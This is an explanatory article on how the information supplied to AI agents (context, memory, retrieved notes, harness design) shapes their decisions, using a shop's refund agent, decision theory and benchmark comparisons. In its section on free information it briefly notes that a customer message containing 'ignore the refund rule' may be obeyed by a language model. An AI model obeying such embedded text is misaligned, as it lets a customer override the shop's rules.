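# How the information supplied to AI agents shapes their decisions: context, memory and data access

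## Agents, context, memory and data access: the basics

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly until a task is complete, letting it use tools and see the results. A language model by itself only turns text into more text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, treats some of that text as requests for action. It carries out each request, for example by looking up an order, editing a file or paying out money, and then gives the result back to the model as more text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and search their own records.

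The model's weights and its context shape what such an agent does. The weights are the numerical parameters set in training, and they stay the same while the agent works. The context is all the text or other input, such as images, that the model receives in one call, and it changes from call to call. A shop that runs a refund agent can seldom alter the weights, but it writes much of the context, and its customers write some of it too. When the agent pays a refund it should have refused, someone has to work out whether the fault lay in the information the model received or in how the model responds to such information, because the two faults need different repairs.

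### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a context and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to everything it sent before, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of rounds.

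The model never opens a database or moves money itself. According to *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model receives a description of each tool and any result it returns, but never the code that produced the result. So if a bug in the shop's order lookup returns another customer's delivery date, the model gets a date that looks like any other. A refusal also reaches the model as text. In the harness that Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes, a forbidden call produces a rejection message in place of the result, and the model then usually tries another way or reports that it could not continue.

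Each call is also stateless, meaning that nothing carries over inside the model from one call to the next. In the standard pattern described in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full history every time, and they can include earlier replies that the model never wrote. The model's "past" is therefore whatever the harness supplies. A feature in beta lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes between requests, but the model still needs the history as input. Codex also resends everything, which Bolin explains is partly to suit customers who do not want OpenAI to retain their data. Resending the history makes the total amount of text sent grow with the square of the conversation's length.

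The context window is the maximum amount of input a model can receive in one call, counted in tokens (words or fragments of words). The model's output has to fit under the same limit. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a limit of one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. When a history nears the limit, the harness can use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue.

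### One refund, call by call

Suppose a shop gives its agent a written refund rule, a database of orders and a store of notes from earlier cases. The rule is to refund in full if the customer asks within 30 days of delivery, and otherwise to pass the case to a member of staff. The agent has two tools, one that looks up an order and one that pays a refund. Whenever something new arrives, the harness searches the notes and adds the best match to the context. On 3 April a customer writes to ask for a refund on a £40 kettle, order 4417.

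1. The harness sends the model the rule, the descriptions of the two tools, the date and the customer's message. The search of the notes finds nothing relevant. The model returns a tool call: look up order 4417.
2. The harness runs the lookup. The record gives 2 March as the delivery date, 32 days before the request and so too late under the rule. The harness searches the notes again, this time with the order record as the query, and finds one that the agent wrote during an earlier case: parcels that the carrier marked as delivered on 2 March in fact arrived on 5 March. It sends the model all the earlier text plus the record and the note.
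3. Counting from 5 March, the request falls on day 29. The model returns a tool call: refund £40 on order 4417. The harness makes the payment.
4. The harness sends the whole history once more, with the payment confirmation at the end. The model returns a message to the customer and no tool call, and the loop stops.

That makes three model calls and two tool calls. Without the note, the same model with the same rule would probably have passed the case to staff.

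### The choice as a formula

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in agents, write each such choice as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $t$ numbers the steps, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, whether a tool call or a message. $I$ stands for the standing instructions, which do not change during the task. $o_t$ is the current observation, the newest thing to arrive. $m_t$ is the retrieved memory, which the survey defines as $\text{Retrieve}(M, o_t)$: the part of the memory store $M$ that a search brings back for that observation. $\theta$ is the weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the decision rule that the weights implement. It takes everything to the right of the bar and assigns a probability to each possible action. The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw from those probabilities. (Machine-learning papers call $\pi_\theta$ a "policy".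 "Decision rule" avoids a mix-up with access policies, which are rules on who may read which data.)

At the second call in the kettle case, $I$ is the refund rule and the tool descriptions, $o_2$ is the order record, and $m_2$ is the note about the carrier. Suppose the decision rule assigns a 95% probability to paying the refund and 5% to passing the case to staff. Then the same model, given the same information in the same way, passes the case to staff about one time in twenty.

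The formula simplifies a real harness. It has no separate term for the history of the task, so that history has to be included in $o_t$ if the model is to receive it. Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) explain in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that the context has to contain enough of the system's state and history for the model to respond correctly, because the agent's decisions depend on one another even though each call to the model is independent.

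Distinguishing $M$, $m_t$ and $\theta$ also clarifies what an agent "remembers". The memory store holds records outside the model and lasts between calls and sessions. The context includes only those records that the harness puts there, and it lasts for one call. The weights hold what the model learned in training, perhaps including that shops usually accept returns for about a month, and customers' messages don't change them. If the shop deletes the note about 2 March from the memory store after the second call, the third call still includes the note because the harness resends the history, but the next customer's case won't include it. If the shop shortens its own return limit to 14 days, the new rule goes into the context, but the weights still reflect the usual limit of about a month.

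### How information gets in

Information reaches the context by several routes, and they differ in who is at the other end.

| Route | Who writes it | When it enters |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions (the refund rule) | The shop's developers, often together with the maker of the harness | At every call, near the top |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever built the tool, sometimes an outside company | At every call, or on demand if the harness holds the details back |
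| The user's request | The customer | On arrival, then at every later call as history |
| Files loaded at the start | The developers or the user | When a session opens; some only when the work reaches a matching folder |
| Retrieved records (manuals, old emails) | Whoever wrote the originals; search software picks the passages | When a search finds a match |
| Tool results (the order record) | The tool, from data that staff, customers or strangers entered | After the model returns a tool call |
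| Memories (notes on earlier cases) | Usually the agent itself, in an earlier session | When a session opens, or when a search finds a match |
| Messages from other agents | Another model, working from its own context | When that agent hands over a task or a result |

The model's own earlier output belongs on the list as well, since it comes back as history at every later call.

Whoever writes a text does not necessarily trigger its loading. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, names three possible triggers: the model, a person, or the harness at a fixed point in its cycle. Letting the model decide makes unsupervised work possible, but then nobody can be certain the material will load when it should.

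The user's request may make up very little of an agent's context. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. System instructions, notes from earlier sessions, project files and various listings take up 7,850 tokens before the user types a 45-token request. The agent then reads four source files, which add another 6,900 tokens. Later it hands some research to a second agent with a separate context. The main agent writes a 120-token task, the second agent reads 6,100 tokens of files, and the main agent receives a 420-token summary. It then changes the code based on that summary. Anything the summary left out is missing from the main agent's context unless it reads the files itself.

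Developers used to speak mainly of prompt engineering, the search for wording that gets good output. In 2025 it began to be displaced by "context engineering", which means choosing what information the model receives. Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read weblog, was using the term by the end of June. In September, Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defined it as curating all the tokens the model receives, including tool results and message history, anew for each call. Peleg Pelc and colleagues make much the same distinction between choosing the wording of a prompt and choosing which information the model gets, at which step and in what position. The word "engineering" may overstate how much control developers have. The Thoughtworks guide warns of an "illusion of control", because the outcome still depends on how the model interprets what it receives. Willison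 (2026) reports a study by Damon McMillan, with 9,649 experiments on 11 models, in which the choice of model made the biggest difference.

### Reachable, retrieved, present, used

Saying that an agent "had" a piece of information can mean four different things. The note about 2 March, for example, is reachable if the agent could obtain it with its tools and permissions, whether or not it ever does. It is retrieved once a search has picked it out of the store for the context. It is present if it is in the context at the call where the model makes the choice. It is used if it changes the probabilities of the possible actions. Information can be present without being retrieved, as the refund rule is. It can also be retrieved and later be absent, since a note retrieved at the second call may be gone by the sixtieth if compaction has dropped it.

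*MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, includes an example of information that was available but never retrieved. A user had stated that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The model was then asked whether she would write one from a distant resort. The search returned two vaguer entries, one of which mentioned only "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". The correct answer was no, but the two entries didn't include the detail needed to reach it.

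Misses of this kind seem to be the most common failure. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must fill in a tool call's inputs from memory, these misses were the largest class of error even for strong memory systems. But as the systems improved, a growing share of the errors came from the model not using evidence that the search had retrieved.

In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of failure with a single file of rules. They gave coding agents nine tasks, each depending on one rule, and ran each task four times in each of eight combinations of harness, model and file name. Claude Code automatically loads a file named CLAUDE.md but not one named AGENTS.md. The agent obeyed three of the rules in every run when the file was named CLAUDE.md and in no run when it was named AGENTS.md, though the text was the same and the agent could still have opened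 the file. Another task depended on a rule ranked above the rest in the file, and every run in every combination failed it, even when the harness had loaded the file. Four runs is a small sample, but differences of four to zero are hard to attribute to chance.

A model can also comply with a rule without using the information it was given. In one setup, the model received no rules but still complied all four times with a rule against a particular Python command, because its weights already led it to avoid that command.

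Showing that a model used its retrieved memories requires a comparison. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026), the same model answers each question once with the retrieved memories and once without them. A second language model then labels the memories beneficial, harmful, ignored (the answer stayed the same) or neutral (the answer changed but was no more or less correct). The label "ignored" is slightly too strong, since a memory might confirm an answer that the model would have given anyway. Some differences between the two answers may also be due to chance, because a model's answers can vary randomly between runs.

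Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with software documentation. On tasks that depended on the right version of Torch, a machine-learning library, agents passed 71.1% with no documents. Documents for the right version raised this by 4.5 points to 75.6%, while having only documents for other versions lowered it by 33.3 points to 37.8%. The effects were closer in size on tasks for the plotting library Matplotlib, with a gain of 7.2 points and a loss of 6. The most likely explanation for the Torch results is that the model weights already contained most of the information the tasks needed, and the wrong documents overrode it.

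## What it means for information to determine a decision

Someone who says that information determined an agent's decision may mean any of three things:

- An agent cannot respond to a difference that never reaches its context. This is true, under conditions that most harnesses meet.
- With the weights fixed, changing the context changes the choice. This is true of some changes and false of others.
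- The information alone fixes the choice. This is false.

These meanings are easy to confuse. If an agent wrongly pays a refund and the shop finds a wrong delivery date in the agent's context, the shop will tend to blame the date, and a correct date might well have changed the outcome. But that doesn't show that every model would have paid the refund given the wrong date, or that this model will refuse next time if the date is correct.

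### The observation limit

Write $c(s)$ for the whole context that the harness assembles in situation $s$, with instructions, history, memories and the latest observation taken together. If situations $s$ and $s'$ produce the same context, then for every action $a$

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid c(s)) = \pi_\theta(a \mid c(s'))$$

The context is the decision rule's only input, so identical contexts give identical probabilities. The choices can still differ, but only because each is a random draw.

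Suppose two customers claim for kettles on 3 April in identical words, and the carrier marked both parcels as delivered on 2 March. One parcel did arrive that day. The other arrived on 5 March, but this time the memory store holds no note about it. The shop owes a refund only on the late parcel. If the agent pays with probability $q$, it is right about the late parcel with probability $q$ and right about the other with probability $1-q$. If the two cases are equally common, the agent is right half the time whatever $q$ is, and a better model would not improve on that without more information.

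Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent's actions change the true state of the world, but the agent receives only an observation, which may be the same for several states. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) defines a strategy so that it must assign the same probabilities to the next action after any two histories with the same observations and actions, even if the true states differed.

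Their running example puts a number on the cost. An agent starts at random on one of four positions on a line, two on each side of a goal. It can try to move left or right, and half of its attempts fail. It can observe its distance from the goal but not which side it is on. If it always makes the same move at a given distance, it never arrives from some of the positions. If it picks left or right by a coin toss, it needs 10 steps on average. If it also uses its history, it needs about 4.74, because a step to the right that increases the distance tells it which side it is on. With full sight it would need 3. (Konsta and colleagues give 4, which is the right figure for a start at either end of the line but not for the average over all four positions.)

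In *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe an agent looking for a printer that keeps ending up in one of two places that both look like "hall" but require different moves. Randomness keeps it from getting stuck there permanently, but they argue that it must remember its earlier actions and observations to behave well across a wide range of environments. For a language model, a harness that drops the history can therefore increase the number of steps an agent needs from 4.74 to 10, even with the same weights.

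The limit applies only to the model, so other parts of the system can still respond to information the model doesn't receive. For example, a harness can send every claim above £500 to staff even if the model never receives the amount. The limit also applies to only one call at a time. An agent that can't tell two parcels apart now may be able to ask the customer for a photograph of the carrier's card, and the reply may distinguish them. A fact can also reach the context without having its own field. If dishonest customers tend to write longer messages, the length of a message carries a little information about fraud, so the agent's choices may still depend on fraud after the fraud field is deleted from the record.

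### Same context, different choices

Changing the context doesn't always change the choice. In the coding-agent tests described earlier, loading a file of rules changed compliance with some rules but not others. The defensible claim is therefore that some changes to the context alter the probabilities. Which changes do so depends on the weights and has to be measured.

The changes needn't add facts about the task. Peleg Pelc and colleagues compare three layouts of one simple agent, which differ in whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the history and whether the tool descriptions come first or last. They report that keeping or removing the reasoning is enough to measurably change performance.

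Any such comparison assumes that the weights stayed the same. A shop that rents its model from a provider should check that both runs used the same version, or it may mistake the effect of an update for an effect of the context.

If two models choose differently in the same context, information alone does not determine the choice. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to providing an example. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on the same harness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

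The two models had the same context only at the start of each game, since different moves lead to different screens. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as deterministic, so with the same game and harness, the contexts could begin to diverge only after the models had produced different output. Random sampling in a model's output would cause some divergence even between two runs of the same model, but it would hardly cause a gap of 55 points.

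A single model doesn't satisfy the claim either, since its choices can vary from run to run on exactly the same information.

Herbert Simon drew a related distinction for human organisations in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He held, as Simonsen explains in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, that decisions rest on factual premises, about the organisation and its surroundings, and on value premises, which include goals and moral and legal constraints. A park foreman's factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs, and his value premises are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreational use. Two foremen with the same budget may send their crews to different jobs because one cares more about tidy lawns. The refund agent gets some of its value premises from the shop's rule, which is in its context. Others, such as how much benefit of the doubt a customer deserves, come from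 the model's weights unless the shop writes them down. Writing them down leaves less room for models to differ, but each model still has to interpret what the shop wrote.

### What a fraud signal is worth

Information helps an agent where it separates situations that call for different actions. In another of Konsta and colleagues' examples, an agent on a three-by-three grid has to reach one corner. With full sight, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It does equally well with just two sensors if they are on the two squares where it should go down instead of right. With the sensors on two badly chosen squares, it needs 2.75 steps.

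The same idea can be used to put a monetary value on information. Suppose 20% of the shop's refund claims are fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent claim costs £100, and refusing an honest one costs £60 in lost business. Approving every claim costs an average of 0.2 × £100 = £20 per claim, while refusing every claim costs 0.8 × £60 = £48, so with no further information the agent does best to approve them all.

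Now the shop adds a signal that flags 90% of frauds and 10% of honest claims. In 100 claims it produces this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 72 |

Refusing is cheaper on average when the probability of fraud is above 37.5%, the point at which the two expected costs are equal ($100p = 60(1-p)$). The probability is 18/26, or 69%, among flagged claims and 2/74, or just under 3%, among the rest. So the agent should refuse flagged claims and approve the others. Refusing eight honest claims at £60 each and approving two frauds at £100 each costs £680 per 100 claims, or £6.80 per claim. The signal is therefore worth £20 − £6.80 = £13.20 per claim. Perfect information would remove the whole £20 cost, so the shop should pay no more than £20 per claim for any source.

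In general, if $L(a, x)$ is the cost of action $a$ when the truth is $x$, and $s$ is the signal, the value of the signal is

$$V = \min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,x)] - \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a,x) \mid s]\right]$$

The first term is the cost of the best single action, here £20, and the second is the average cost of the best action for each signal, here £6.80.

A signal can be informative and still have no value for the decision. If it flagged 30% of frauds and 20% of honest claims, a flag would raise the probability of fraud from 20% to 27%. That is still below the 37.5% threshold, so the agent should approve the claim with or without the flag.

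The £13.20 also depends on the agent acting correctly on the flags. If the model's decision rule gives them no weight, the shop pays for the flags and still loses £20 per claim.

### When free information does harm

The value $V$ can never be negative, so free information can't make decisions worse on average. I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1967. A decision maker who receives free information can always do what they would have done without it, and will choose another action only when it is better in expectation.

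In the early 1950s, David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a degraded copy of the first. This means that someone could produce the second from the first by dropping detail or adding noise. For example, if a fraud system gives a score from 0 to 100 and the harness passes on only whether it exceeds 70, an ideal decision maker can do at least as well with the full score, however bad each kind of mistake is. If neither source is a degraded copy of the other, which one is better may depend on how bad each kind of mistake is.

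These results concern an ideal decision maker, who knows how reliable each signal is, updates probabilities correctly and always picks the action with the lowest expected loss. It must also be able to disregard something it has read without any effect on how it handles everything else, and what it reads must not change its goals. If a customer's message includes the words "ignore the refund rule", an ideal decision maker treats them as information about the customer, while a language model may follow them as an instruction.

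A model may also be unable to ignore information it has been given. Suppose that adding flags to the context makes the refund agent stricter in general, so that it refuses a share $r$ of the claims that carry no flag. The cost per claim is then £6.80 + £41.20$r$. Once $r$ passes about 32%, the cost exceeds £20, and the shop would do better to withhold the flags, even though they are accurate and free.

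Some evidence shows that extra text can do harm. The clearest comes from the Torch tests in the previous section, where agents did far worse with documents for the wrong versions than with none. An ideal reader would have discounted those documents according to the chance that they didn't apply. The amount of text may matter too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that a fuller context window "can slightly impair performance", though it doesn't measure that effect separately.

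### Testing what made the difference

Whether an item influenced a choice depends on what would have happened without it. For a human decision that is usually a matter of guesswork. For an agent, a developer can restore the exact context, alter one item and run the call again, because the weights stay fixed and the model keeps nothing from the earlier call. (Researchers have done this with transcripts of real incidents, and similar comparisons show how reading and conversation shift the beliefs that a model states.)

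To test the carrier note in the kettle case, the shop would save the context of the call that led to the refund, run that call 100 times, and count the refunds. Then it would delete the note and do the same again. The leave-one-out effect of item $i$ on action $a$ is the difference between the two frequencies, as an estimate of

$$\Delta_i = \pi_\theta(a \mid c) - \pi_\theta(a \mid c \setminus i)$$

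where $c \setminus i$ is the context without the item. If the agent pays 95 times with the note and 3 times without it, the effect is 0.92.

Repeating the runs helps distinguish a real change from chance. A fall in the refund rate from 95% to 80% is more than three standard errors with 100 runs in each condition, but only about one with ten, so the fall could easily be chance in the smaller test.

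Deleting a note also shortens the context and may leave a gap where a search result would normally appear. Changing "5 March" to "2 March" inside the note keeps the form the same and tests the date itself. The developer also has to decide how much of the task to rerun. Keeping the rest of the history fixed measures the effect on one choice. Rerunning the task from the start measures the effect on the outcome, but the agent may then find the same fact by another route. Late in a task, the agent may already have written "the parcel arrived on 5 March" in a message, in which case deleting the original note leaves the fact in the context.

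Leave-one-out testing gives misleading scores when items overlap. Suppose two notes both give 5 March as the true date, and either is enough for the agent to pay the refund. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the decision, so both score zero even though the refund depended entirely on the notes.

Regression-based attribution deals with this by deleting items in random combinations. For each combination the developer records the refund probability $p$, then fits

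$$p \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if item $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the item's score. It estimates the average effect of adding that item across many versions of the context, instead of its effect in the one full version.

This catches the duplicate notes, but it has a blind spot of its own. Compare them with a case where the agent pays only if two items are both present, say a note with the true date and a rule that lets such notes overrule the carrier. If each item is present in a random half of the runs, the scores are:

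| | Leave-one-out score of each item | Regression score of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Either item is enough | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both items are needed | 1 | 0.5 |

The regression gives the same item scores to opposite arrangements. Leave-one-out distinguishes them, but in the lower row it attributes the entire effect to each item. The remedy is to run all four combinations of the two suspect items, or to add a term for the pair to the regression. With 20 items there are over a million combinations, so the developer has to choose which items to suspect.

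An agent's explanation of why it paid does not establish which information determined the decision. The explanation is the output of another call, and the model produces it from the same history that anyone else could read. If that history includes a refund rule and a note about the carrier, a good explanation will cite them whether or not they affected the payment. In one of the coding tests in the previous section, a model avoided a forbidden command in every run without having received the rule against it. Had the rule been in the context, the model could have cited it as a reason, even though deleting it would have changed nothing. A stated reason can still suggest which item to delete first.

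### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 provides a large comparison of this sort, with the same weights and two ways of managing context. In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

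The headline scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter. They come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
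| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort the gap runs from 36 points at the top setting to 80 at the low one.

These percentages depend on how many actions a model takes, so they are not shares of games solved. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the human baseline's number of actions divided by the model's, squared and capped at 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the full score. An agent that has to keep rediscovering how a game works can therefore lose most of its score while still finishing levels.

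The same weights therefore produced very different results under different context management, which strongly supports the claim that changing the context can change a model's choices. The adapter adds more of the model's own earlier work, not hints about the games. ARC Prize maintains that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game.

A harness can supply the answers to a model. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter doesn't seem to do this, since TNW notes that it relies on documented features open to any developer.

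It is harder to say which part of the adapter raised the score, because it changes at least two things at once, retained reasoning and compaction, and ARC Prize published no scores for either alone. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model still received a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but according to OpenAI it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. That test also combined both changes in one score, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher result.

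Loss of information is the natural explanation, and the example of the agent on the line shows how much losing the history can hurt performance. But OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so a history without that reasoning is unfamiliar input. Some of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing content. Compaction also leaves more of the context window free, which may help by itself. The interfaces may also have differed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features available for Claude.

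Chance is a weaker explanation, because the adapter scored far higher at all six settings. ARC Prize does base each score on a single run, which may be why Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

The most widely shared comparison, according to TNW, set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. The two differed in both weights and harness, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Separating the effects of the harness's parts would require running one model several times under each of four conditions: retained reasoning only, compaction only, both, and neither. A fifth condition could supply retained reasoning from a different game. If that also helped, the benefit would come from the format rather than from what the model had worked out.

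## How a model turns context into a choice

A language model turns a context into a choice one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A tool call such as "refund £40 on order 4417" is a string of tokens produced this way. The probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$ of a whole action $a$ in context $c$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it.

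Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. Attention is how text already in the context affects the next token.

### Attention

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then revises the vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The attention step works like this:

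1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices from the weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind the token has to offer, and the value is the information itself.
2. For token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$ it can draw on. The better the match, the higher the score.
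3. The layer converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. (These are recalculated for every context, unlike the trained weights $\theta$.)
4. It averages the values using the attention weights and adds the result to token $i$'s vector.

In symbols, with $d$ as the length of the query and key vectors,

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

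Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first belongs to the carrier's delivery date. Their attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The harness then adds the note about the true delivery date, and one of the note's tokens scores 3. That token gets 64% of the attention, and the carrier's date falls from 67% to 24% even though its score is still 2.

The order of the context can affect a model's choice even when the content is identical, because in most language models a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A sentence can therefore alter every prediction after it, but not how the model encoded the text before it. If the refund rule comes before the customer's message, the model encodes the message in light of the rule. If the rule comes after, the model encodes the message as if the rule weren't there, and only later tokens can combine the two.

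A context of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ pairs to relate, as Anthropic's guide to context engineering points out, or about half that if tokens draw only on earlier ones. A context ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs. Anthropic argues that this stretches a model's ability to capture the relationships, and that models are also trained less on long texts because short ones are more common in the training data. It calls the resulting decline in recall "context rot" and describes it as gradual and milder in some models than in others.

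Some arithmetic shows how length could do harm. Say one relevant token scores 5 points above every other token. Among 1,000 others it gets 13% of the attention weight, and among 100,000 it gets 0.15%. If its lead is 15 points, it still gets 97% among 100,000. Length matters most, then, when the relevant text stands out only a little from the rest. (This is a caricature, since a real model runs many attention operations side by side in each of dozens of layers.)

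### Context as evidence

Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the context without any change to their weights, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. One account of it treats the context as evidence that the model adds to a prior belief. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) writes the odds of a concept $c$ against its alternative $c'$, after a context $x$, as

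$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which comes from training, and the second is the weight of the evidence. This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, where the weights of independent pieces of evidence are added together.

Suppose the refund agent's model starts with a 10% probability that the shop is lenient about claims a few days late, which is odds of 1 to 9. The harness then adds notes on earlier cases of staff accepting such claims. If each note is three times as likely at a lenient shop as at a strict one, it multiplies the odds by 3, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds. One note therefore raises the probability to 25%, two to 50% and three to 75%. An agent that pays when leniency is more likely than not would refuse the claim with one note and pay it with three.

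Models seem to get less out of each further example than this. *Belief Dynamics* therefore has the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples $N$. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, puts the tipping point at

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds (negative for a sceptical model), $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the returns diminish. With $b = -2.2$ and $\gamma = 1.1$, the refund example gives:

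| Notes in the context | Probability of "lenient", full weight ($\alpha = 0$) | Probability of "lenient", diminishing returns ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 90% | 50% |
| 9 | over 99% | 75% |
| 16 | over 99% | 90% |

In both versions, the choice hardly moves at first and then flips over a fairly short stretch. *Belief or Circuitry?* also makes $b$ depend on a hypothesis's complexity, so a complicated hypothesis needs more evidence than a simple one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes a similar assumption about which strategies a model acquires in training.

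The best support comes from artificial tasks for which researchers can calculate the right answer. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews two cases. Xie and colleagues (2022) proved that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple random processes will infer which process generated the text it is given, as Bayes' rule requires, if the processes are distinct enough. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2026) compared small transformers with exact Bayesian answers in controlled tests. The review stresses that neither result covers arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

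Models differ a good deal in how far realistic evidence moves them. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models scientific hypotheses with up to 16 pieces of evidence on each, and measured how far their log-odds moved towards the truth. Qwen3, run without extended reasoning, moved furthest, a shift that multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 moved least, with a factor of about 1.4. Starting from even odds, Qwen3 would end at 73% and Claude Opus 5 at 58%. Weak evidence should move a belief only slightly, so a small shift isn't necessarily a mistake. But if the two models started from the same belief, they can't both have weighed the same evidence correctly.

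A good fit to the curve gives the account only limited support, because almost any mechanism that switches smoothly between two answers would produce an S-shape. A model that copies the most recent pattern could produce one too, and *Belief or Circuitry?* set out to distinguish these explanations. The account also predicts that if the notes are interchangeable as evidence, shuffling them should change nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, but the order often does affect models' answers.

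### Context as a temporary change to the weights

A second account starts from the network's arithmetic. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of a layer's feed-forward network. Let $a_1$ be the vector that attention passes to it for the current token when a certain passage is in the context, and $a_0$ the vector it passes when the passage is missing. Define

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_1 - a_0)\,a_0^{\top}}{\lVert a_0 \rVert^2}$$

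Multiplying out gives $(W + \Delta W)\,a_0 = W a_1$. Supplying the passage therefore has the same effect on what the network computes as leaving it out and slightly altering the weights.

For example, let $W$ leave a two-number vector unchanged, with $a_0 = (1, 0)$ and $a_1 = (1, 0.5)$. Then $\Delta W$ adds half of the first number to the second. The altered matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(1, 0.5)$, which is the output $W$ gives when the passage is present.

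*Learning without training* (2025) derived this result and showed that $\Delta W$ always has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column of numbers and a single row. Many transformers also carry a copy of each vector past the attention step, in which case the equivalence requires adding an extra vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proved a version for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models, under a mild condition on the network's internal values. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the original result and examined the updates in a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, but left language models for later work.

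The mathematics is sound, but it explains less than the phrase "learning without training" suggests. The identity holds for any passage, even gibberish, so a developer can't use it to predict whether a passage will help, mislead or do nothing. The equivalent weight change also disappears when the context is removed. And because $\Delta W$ depends on $a_0$, which differs from token to token and from layer to layer, the context doesn't produce one new set of weights that the shop could save and use for the next customer.

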